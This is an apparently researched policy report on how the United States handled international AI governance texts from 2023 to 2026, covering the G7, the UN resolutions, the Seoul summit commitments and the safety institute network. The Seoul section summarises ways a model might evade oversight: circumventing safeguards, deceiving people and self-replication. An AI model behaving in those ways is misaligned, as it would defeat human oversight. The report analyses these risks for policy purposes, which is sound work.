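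There is little evidence that Trump's negotiators removed the warnings. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, describes the change of emphasis from risk to prosperity as deliberate and credits Canada, the host, with designing the summit. It says Trump was "fully on board", which is evidence that the United States agreed to the change but not that it drafted the text. Canada may, however, have drafted a text that it knew Washington would accept, four months after the United States had refused to sign the declaration in Paris.

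The same researchers count 24 AI commitments at the 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, during Trump's first term, and find that 21 of them dealt with risks. These were hardly warnings of catastrophe, since a third of the 24 promoted gender equality, but they suggest that Trump had no fixed objection to G7 texts about AI's dangers.

### Paris and Evian in 2026

On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital ministers met in Paris and agreed that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and in "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". Of all the G7 texts the Trump administration has joined, this one comes closest to the Code's list of severe risks, though it omits nuclear weapons and self-replication. The ministers called for a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks they named. They also commended the OECD's revised reporting framework and planned talks on making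 methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

The American delegation's position on electricity and natural resources is better documented. Agence Europe reported in *G7 agrees to protect minors online* that American reservations led the ministers to say less about the sustainability of data centres than France had hoped. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, nevertheless called the Americans constructive and said they had at first not accepted that the subject needed discussion. Neither she nor Agence Europe mentioned a dispute over the sentence on weapons.

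The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they cited "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, including for the financial system. They also asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. These points make up one paragraph of a statement on the economy, and the leaders did not mention biological or chemical weapons in it.

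Bitter (2026) gives a more generous account in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, an analysis for the G7 Research Group, writing that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. That language comes from a separate statement on protecting children online, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published. In it, the leaders wanted evaluations of how AI models and algorithms affect minors, not tests of dangerous systems.

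The Trump administration showed more of how it saw the danger that week when, on 12 June, it cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models. Anthropic shut them down worldwide in response, Bitter writes. Cybersecurity experts worried that Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds flaws in software, could help attackers as well as defenders, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist", the Florida radio station WOKV reported.

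Trump, Rubio, Bessent and Lutnick then joined the other leaders and several AI executives for lunch on the final day. They discussed an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that democratic countries might set safety standards together, which would help them keep access to frontier models. The governments also discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the new restrictions. Trump said afterwards that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States had to be careful with it.

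Lehane speaks for a company, and the leaders did not include a standards forum in their growth statement. If Washington did set one up, its standard could count as a rule in the sense this report uses, because allies might have to meet it before they could use the models. The United States would lead in writing the standard and would still decide who got access. This arrangement would be quite different from the international oversight bodies the United States opposed in the G20.

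In 2025, the United States stayed involved in the G7's AI work while the group's statements dropped their language about risk. By the summer of 2026, however, the Trump administration had agreed to a G7 warning about biological and chemical misuse and had acted on its own concerns about cyberattacks. The main gap is loss of control, which no G7 statement described here from Trump's second term mentions, although his officials have twice endorsed a reporting framework based on a Code that lists self-replication as a risk.

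US officials may find the Hiroshima Process easy to accept because it is voluntary, even though Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents of Achievement* describes its purpose as "an inclusive global governance on AI". The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then have much more say over first drafts, so it should be easier to tell which omissions from G7 texts are its own choices.

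## Did the 2024 UN resolution led by the United States address catastrophic risk?

Resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's first on AI, barely addresses catastrophic risk. The text, adopted on 21 March 2024, does not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe, and comes closest in half a sentence about accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". American diplomats wrote the first draft and ran the negotiations, so the omission was probably their choice, but it did not reflect their government's view of the danger. On the day of adoption, Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, named "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" among the things governments must address.

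### From the first draft to 123 co-sponsors

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, circulated a draft resolution on 13 December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. She wanted all 193 members to support it, a goal she called "crazily ambitious" in Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Her diplomats chose the General Assembly over the Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers.

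Even the early version of the resolution was about "AI for good". Axios reported that under it, governments would promote the use of AI against hunger and encourage rich countries and big technology companies to fund AI development in poorer countries. They would also let outsiders report flaws in the safety and cybersecurity of AI systems, and condemn any misuse of AI that undermined peace or human rights. Axios did not mention any passage on catastrophic harm.

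More than 120 countries sent in "thousands" of suggestions, an American official said in Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024). Another official counted 42 hours of group negotiations and hundreds of hours of talks with individual countries, according to an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), developing countries obtained new wording on threats to jobs and on the basic infrastructure people need to use AI, such as electricity and broadband. The adopted text describes this infrastructure as "digital infrastructure connectivity" and does not mention electricity.

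The talks with Russia, China and Cuba were harder. American officials described "lots of heated conversations", but one also said of the three governments that "we did generally include most of their suggested edits", according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). The officials did not say which edits. The first draft's condemnation of misuse is missing from the adopted text, but it is unclear who wanted it removed.

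The draft that the United States submitted on 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China. Thomas-Greenfield had been seeking China's support since December, and China became a co-sponsor before the General Assembly adopted the resolution. The resolution ended up with 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

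The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. A Reuters report in the Khaleej Times incorrectly stated that Russia and China voted in favour.

### What "safe, secure and trustworthy" covers

Biden's officials took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from his October 2023 executive order, in which he also asked companies about biological weapons and self-copying models. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses the phrase differently, for civilian systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respect human rights, international law and privacy, and serve sustainable development. Of these qualities, reliability has the most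 to do with accidents, but a reliable model could still help someone make a pathogen.

The resolution covers risk in one paragraph of its preamble, which raises the concern that badly designed or maliciously used AI could slow progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, health, education and other subjects that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The paragraph also lists bias, discrimination, unreliable information, violations of privacy and wider gaps between rich and poor countries in access to technology. It ends with half a sentence on accidents and malicious actors. That wording is broad enough to cover both a terrorist with an engineered virus and a gang running an email scam, and the resolution does not specify how severe such events could be.

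Some of the measures they recommended would nevertheless help against catastrophic risks:

- States should encourage ways of finding, testing for and reducing risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems. A developer could do this by checking whether a model gives useful advice on pathogens, although the governments did not name any danger to test for.
- Users and outside researchers should be able to report flaws, misuse and incidents after a system's release.
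- States should invest more in physical security and in the security of AI systems, which would make it harder to steal a dangerous model.
- People should oversee systems that make or support decisions about individuals, for instance by reviewing automated decisions. This might help the elderly man in Harris's London speech, who loses his healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm. It has little to do with a system that deceives its overseers.

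The governments mentioned large language models, the technology behind most frontier AI, only once, where they asked for more linguistic diversity in training data.

States also limited what they asked of one another in the resolution. They would take these measures "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities and circumstances". The firmest request is that states stop using systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. A system capable of killing millions arguably poses such a risk, but the request covers using a system, not developing it, and nobody has the job of deciding which systems qualify.

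*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), an analysis published by the American Society of International Law, notes that the resolution created no rules, treaty-drafting process or form of international governance. The United States therefore remained free to develop AI as it liked. It did agree that the UN "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on trustworthy AI, a statement its diplomats seem unlikely to have written two years later.

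### Leaving out military uses

The resolution covers only "the non-military domain". The United States chose this limit, and according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024), an official said the administration wanted to keep military uses on a separate track. The main product of that track was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that the United States had drafted on its own. By the time of the American Society of International Law's analysis, 54 countries backed it. According to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, Thomas-Greenfield hoped the negotiations over 78/265 would be a model for talks on military AI.

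The resolution excluded military uses of AI, which ruled out any discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, and of biological or cyber weapons that states might develop for their armed forces. That exclusion does not explain why the resolution also omitted the danger of a terrorist using a commercial chatbot to make a pathogen, or of a company losing control of a civilian model. The United States could have included both dangers without addressing military AI.

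### Why the United States chose development

The simplest explanation is the General Assembly's membership. Most members are developing countries, and no text could have reached consensus without them. Many had no part in the G7's work, and only 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Data Center Knowledge, the Biden administration turned to the UN after critics complained that earlier AI agreements had left developing nations out. Developing countries had an interest in AI for medicine, farming and schools, and few of them had companies that could train a frontier model.

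In the week when Thomas-Greenfield circulated her draft, the United States was in a tiny minority in the Assembly, which had voted overwhelmingly for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. The United States may also have seen a popular resolution on technology as a way to recover some standing. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) linked the resolution to Biden's aim of "restoring our American leadership at the United Nations". China was competing for that role, since it had launched its own initiative on global AI governance the previous October and had investments across the developing world.

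When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the resolution, she said AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, but her example was deepfakes that could distort political debate. Harris had used "existential" in a similarly broad sense in London.

### Did breadth empty the text?

One official told Roll Call that Resolution 78/265 was based on the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House, and officials told Defense One that it mirrored the Biden administration's executive order and built on the Bletchley Declaration. This is a fair description of the remedies, since testing before release, incident reports, security and the labelling of AI-generated content all reappear in the resolution. But the earlier texts also included the purpose of the testing. The companies promised to look for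 biological and cybersecurity dangers, and the governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophe.

The best argument for the resolution is that every UN member, including Russia and Cuba, accepted that countries should look for risks in AI systems before putting them into use. A catastrophe could begin in any country with a capable model, so a principle that applies beyond American allies has some value. The American Society of International Law's analysis credits the resolution with winning more support than its predecessors, and Thomas-Greenfield called it "just the first step".

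Critics can reply that governments accepted the principle because it was so loose. The resolution has no enforcement mechanism. Data Center Knowledge noted that China was already pursuing rules that would make generative AI "adhere to the core socialist values", and Roll Call found it unclear whether the resolution would affect China's reported use of AI to suppress dissent among the Uyghurs. If China can accept the human rights passages, the strongest part of the text, without changing its policy, the looser passages on risk seem unlikely to change any other country's.

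Both arguments assume that the United States traded a warning about catastrophe for votes, but there is little sign that it did. China, Brazil, India and Kenya had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley Park in November. Russia and Cuba had not been at Bletchley and might have objected, but if Axios described the December draft accurately, the Americans had left the subject out before negotiations began. The remaining criticism is that the United States led the drafting and did not include a sentence on biological weapons. Perhaps its officials thought the summits were the right place for that subject. One of them told Defense One that future UN work on AI would take place in the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Neither would be an obvious place to test a model for dangerous knowledge.

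### China's resolution and the Global Digital Compact

China announced its own resolution soon after the American one. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024 with American support and more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role".

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) says even less about danger than the American text. Its subject is capacity building, meaning help for developing countries with the skills, equipment and institutions that AI requires. It acknowledges that misused AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" but lists none beyond bias, discrimination and unequal access. Like the American text, it excludes military uses.

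Supporting the text committed the United States to little. Any transfer of technology would be "on mutually agreed terms", so no American company would have to hand anything over. Fu said China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance, but the text gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in development cooperation.

Fu used the governments' call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" against the United States, arguing that the US Treasury's proposed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI did not fit that description. The United States could not easily object to the wording, because its own resolution used almost the same phrase.

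In both resolutions, the Assembly looked ahead to the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, and the United States joined the consensus. In it, governments promised to create within the UN an independent international scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a global dialogue on AI governance where governments and others could discuss policy.

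Neither of the new UN bodies promised in the Compact would have any authority over developers. Biden's officials could see the bodies as an extension of the cooperation they had accepted elsewhere, and Thomas-Greenfield had presented Resolution 78/265 as a complement to the negotiations on the Compact, according to UN DESA. But the Compact went further than both resolutions by requiring new bodies, which the Trump administration later opposed.

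### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed only one text in this period that could create legal duties, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted the convention in May 2024, after two years of work in which the United States took part as one of 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

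The Council of Europe's AI convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not about catastrophic risk, and its exemptions cover much of the activity that might cause a catastrophe. Governments need not apply it to systems that protect national security. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* interprets this exemption as a sign that a binding UN treaty on AI may be out of reach. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concludes that the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity will probably limit the convention's effect.

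The private-sector exemption matters more for frontier AI, because companies develop nearly all of it. A state that joins the convention must address the risks from private developers, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations from Norway and the EU, which said they would apply the obligations to companies, and from Ukraine, which chose "other appropriate measures". The United States has made no declaration. If it joined, it could follow Ukraine and leave American developers under whatever domestic law existed.

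The United States is some way from joining the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward the three. To ratify, a US president would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

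In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a signatory from doing anything that would defeat a treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, although it treats many of its provisions as customary law. Portfolio also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, letting governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights without changing their laws at once.

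The signal in the American case came from Biden. A signatory can free itself from the Article 18 duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, and the Dutch database lists no such step by the Trump administration. Leaving the signature in place has no drawback while the convention is not in force.

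## What did the United States accept at the Seoul summit in 2024?

In Seoul the United States agreed that an advanced AI model could pose "severe risks" by helping terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. It also agreed to work with other governments on thresholds for when such risks become severe, in time for the next summit in France. Governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal by then. Sixteen companies, nine of them American, went further and promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set beforehand.

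### Three texts and who joined them

South Korea and Britain hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and agreed on the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Ministers met in person the next day and adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. None of the three documents is binding.

The United States joined the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent with the EU, the other G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, the same governments that had taken part in Sunak's session on testing at Bletchley Park. In the Declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and referred to a "broad range of risks", but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also said they aimed to strengthen "international cooperation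 on AI governance" by working with the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies. The Biden administration accepted this wording, although the Trump administration later objected to AI governance in some of the same bodies.

The Statement of Intent is about research. The leaders listed steps their governments might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building joint tests, and qualified most of them with "as appropriate". They also hoped to develop a network of the bodies doing this work, which the United States soon began setting up.

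The Ministerial Statement has the widest membership, with 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this text, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it could not join the leaders' texts. China sent a delegation to that meeting, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* credits it with engaging in the safety discussions. The UK did not explain why China did not join the statement. As with the Bletchley testing plan, China discussed the danger but did not join the United States in endorsing the text.

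### What the ministers called severe

Paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement contain most of what the United States accepted about catastrophic risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the statement in full.

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers accepted a role for governments in creating frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, and identifying thresholds. Ten governments had accepted a similar evaluation role at Bletchley, and 27 accepted this one, although "promoting" outside tests requires slightly less of a government than making sure they happen.

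The frameworks apply to models that are "commercially or publicly available". This leaves out military systems and, on a strict reading, powerful models that a company uses only internally. Geoffrey Cain, an author who writes about Chinese surveillance, complained to The Washington Times (2024) that democracies and authoritarian governments were fighting over who would control the most advanced AI and how they would use it. The newspaper reported that critics thought the summit had not properly addressed the use of AI as a weapon in that contest. The critics were right about the texts, but the United States was also handling military AI separately at the UN.

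Paragraph 1.3 covers AI help with making, acquiring or using chemical and biological weapons or their "means of delivery", such as equipment for spreading a toxin. The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties that ban both kinds of weapon and with Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. The United States was already bound by these instruments, so it took on no new duty.

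In paragraph 1.4, the ministers turned to models that evade human oversight. They distinguished a model's capability to do this from its "propensity", or how likely it is to do it when it can. The ministers named several ways that a model could evade oversight:

- getting around its safeguards
- manipulating or deceiving people
- "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission, which means copying itself to other computers and adjusting to keep running there

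The ministers wanted more evidence about highly capable AI agents but also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems. They suggested working with developers on safeguards, such as meaningful human oversight.

The ministers recognized that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, so they did not claim that any model of 2024 had one. But their language on loss of control is much more specific than that of the Bletchley Declaration or the G7's Hiroshima Code. The Hiroshima Code mentions self-copying models but not deception.

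| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest description of harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | No strong adjective | "severe" |
| Weapons | Special concern about biotechnology | Not mentioned | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Special concern about cybersecurity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
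| Control | "Unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned | Capability or propensity to evade oversight |
| Thresholds | None | None | Governments plan to identify them |
| China | Joined | Not invited | Attended but did not join |

The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Seoul texts, which use "severe" instead. Alabama Public Radio (2024) used "catastrophic" in its report on the summit's opening, but only when recalling what governments had said at Bletchley. "Severe" is milder and covers more cases. A poison attack that killed a hundred people, for example, would presumably be severe but not catastrophic in the sense Bletchley's signatories seem to have meant.

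The ministers' description of the risks was less forceful but more useful to testers. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful advice on a nerve agent or tries to copy itself to another server, but it cannot test for "catastrophe" directly. The choice of wording therefore does not show that Washington had become less worried. The omission of cyberattacks is harder to defend, since Biden had included them in his executive order. The order also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the ministers left out too.

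Some of the wording may have come from the United States. In London, Harris had called for action on the "full spectrum of AI risk", and the ministers began their safety section by calling it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Biden's order had also listed evading human control through deception. Whether or not the wording was American, US officials could accept these passages without changing their views.

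### The threshold promise

The British government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. In the statement itself, the ministers planned only to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They did not promise to adopt a threshold or say what any government would do if a model crossed one.

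In Seoul, the United States went further than it had at Bletchley by agreeing to do some of the preparatory work for an international rule, but it did not agree to the rule itself.

Governments seem to have arrived at the French summit in February 2025 without a joint proposal. Trump's inauguration three weeks earlier cannot fully explain this, because Biden's officials had had almost eight months to produce a proposal and 26 other countries had also planned to do so.

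The task was also technically difficult. That month the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared several ways of drawing the line. The Forum is an industry body for leading developers, so it has an interest in the answer, but the trade-offs it describes are real:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computing went into training a model, as in Biden's order. It is only loosely connected to what the model can do.
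- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. The link to the hazard is more direct, but testers may miss how people will use the model once it is on the market.
- A risk threshold depends on an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It comes closest to what governments care about, but such estimates are harder to make than capability tests.
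- An outcome-based threshold starts from results that nobody should tolerate and works back through scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them.

The ministers had allowed for all of these in their list of possible criteria, which ranged from capabilities and safeguards to how widely a model is used. Such a long list is hard to turn into a numerical threshold, though it is easy to agree on.

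In June 2025, four months after the French summit, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still found that risks, threat models and thresholds varied from one developer to another. It partly answered a question the ministers had left open about how much help to a terrorist counts as meaningful. It argued that safety frameworks are most useful where a frontier model adds to the danger and is not just "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is an industry view, and governments have not adopted it as a shared threshold.

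### The companies' commitments

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The American firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. China's Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement the next day.

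According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit. In it, the company would:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models were to them.
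3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold, including continuing only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the line.

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk low enough.

The ministers wanted thresholds to mark where a risk becomes severe, while the companies' thresholds mark how much risk they will accept after applying safeguards. Suppose that a model, with its safeguards removed, could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The ministers would call that risk severe. The company could still release the model if its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or limiting who can use it, reduced the danger enough. If no measure could do so, the company has promised to stop. Michelle Donelan, the British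 technology secretary, made the same division when she said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model and countries would decide where risks become severe.

On paper, the companies went further than the United States did in Seoul, because no government there promised to stop anything. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Newsday (2024) noted that companies had made "lofty-sounding but non-binding" promises before, and Cain told The Washington Times that voluntary pledges would not solve "a problem as enormous as this one".

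Biden administration officials had some influence over the text, even though the United States did not announce it. All seven companies that had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 signed in Seoul, and one paragraph of the new document lists their eight earlier promises as "current best practices". The thresholds and the promise to stop were new. The companies were also supposed to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". For nine of the 16 companies, that meant the US government, which would be consulted but would have no power to overrule them. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "welcome" the Statement of Intent but only "note" the commitments. In diplomatic language, noting a document usually stops short of endorsing it.

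The Seoul commitments did not address the dispute at Bletchley over open-source AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, had warned there that once a developer releases an open-source system, "anybody can use it and tune it for malicious purposes", as PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported. In Seoul the companies promised strong security only for "unreleased" model weights, so Meta could sign and still publish the weights of its Llama models. But the promise to stop should be more demanding for a company like Meta, because it cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove.

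More companies signed later, and the UK government added names to its list in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organizations, including the American chipmaker NVIDIA. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined nine safety policies that had appeared since its previous analysis and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. Together with the earlier policies, that makes at least a dozen, so probably more than half of the signatories had published something. This is a much better record than the governments have on their thresholds, but publishing a framework is easier than following it, and no published document can establish whether a company would really abandon a valuable model.

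### Harris and Raimondo

Harris represented the United States at the leaders' session, as she had at Bletchley, but she spoke by video. Manila Bulletin's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* described the Seoul meeting as an interim summit that drew less important figures from governments and companies than Bletchley had. An American delegation also took part in the ministers' sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024).

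The clearest American statement came from Raimondo in Washington, who released a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute as the summit opened. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she spoke of "the very real dangers of AI" if people did not develop and deploy it responsibly. She did not name the dangers, so her statement adds little to what the ministers said about weapons and control.

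Raimondo argued that "safety fosters innovation" and that Americans had to work with their partners so that the "rules of the road" for AI would be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The last phrase seems to exclude China, whose delegation was about to meet American officials in Seoul. The Biden administration wanted the United States and its partners to write international rules on AI, but Raimondo was not describing a global regulator.

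## How did the United States found the network of AI safety institutes, and what became of it?

The United States announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in May 2024, hosted its first meeting that November and became its first chair. It is still a member under Trump, but the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, the network did the same that December, and Britain took over as coordinator. American officials have continued to influence the network's advice on testing AI models, although Australia's accounts of two later joint tests do not list the United States as a participant.

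The network lets government testing bodies compare methods and share work, but it has no power over developers or governments. Joining it therefore meant cooperating on risk without accepting international rules.

### From two institutes to ten members

The network grew out of the memorandum on testing that Raimondo and Donelan signed on 1 April 2024. The American and British institutes would develop tests together, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and look into exchanging staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. Donelan told Parliament that the two sides wanted an "interoperable programme of work" (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)), presumably so that each institute could use the other's results.

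The two governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries. Seven weeks later, as the Seoul summit opened, Raimondo announced the network. Its partners at that point were the institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore and the EU's AI Office, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit*. The network's founding document was the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which leaders had expressed hope for one.

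CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Italy and Germany, which had joined the Seoul statement, were potential members, but that in September Raimondo and the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the last initial member. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Italy and Germany are represented only through the EU. Kenya is the only member that had not joined the Seoul statement. Its inclusion fits the Biden administration's effort to involve developing countries, and Kenya had sponsored the American resolution at the UN that spring.

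### What the members agreed in San Francisco

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Technical staff from the member governments met AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from some governments outside the network.

In their mission statement, the members described the network as a forum for technical experts and said they wanted a "common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of more countries. The passage in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* names no particular danger. Biden's officials also hoped the network would help "avoid a patchwork of global governance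 that could hamper innovation", so they were already presenting technical cooperation as a way to spare companies conflicting rules.

TIME reported that Raimondo told the meeting to "make sure AI is serving people, not the other way around". She may have meant loss of control, but the remark could equally be about jobs or surveillance.

Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million in new funding, mainly for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). The members were concerned about child sexual abuse material, nonconsensual sexual images, fraud and impersonation.

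| Donor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency, USAID | $3.8 million for one fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship on reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and reducing those risks |
| Australia, through its science agency, CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing those risks |
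| AI Safety Fund, a joint effort of AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards against harm to security and public safety from what models produce |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | The network's research agenda |

The total of $11 million counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money. Including all four years of Korean money would bring it to about $16.7 million. But the American pledge was for AI work in poorer countries generally, and only part of it would go to synthetic content. Nobody set money aside specifically for biological weapons or loss of control, though the AI Safety Fund's purpose was broad enough to include dangerous instructions from a chatbot.

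Even under Biden, the network was never the main place where the United States studied catastrophic risk. Alongside the network, the United States announced a separate taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), led by the US AI Safety Institute, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce would test models for risks in nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. There are good reasons not to share such work with the network's nine other members, since a thorough test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would itself be dangerous to release.

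### The joint statement on risk assessment

The members also agreed on what a good risk assessment looks like. It should be:

- actionable
- transparent
- comprehensive
- multistakeholder
- iterative
- reproducible

These six qualities describe how to carry out an assessment, but not which dangers to assess or how much risk is too much. The statement therefore did not give governments the threshold that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the French summit. The members acknowledged that the science was still developing and that each worked in its own "unique context", and they left how to apply the qualities to later discussions.

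### Why three laboratories got different scores

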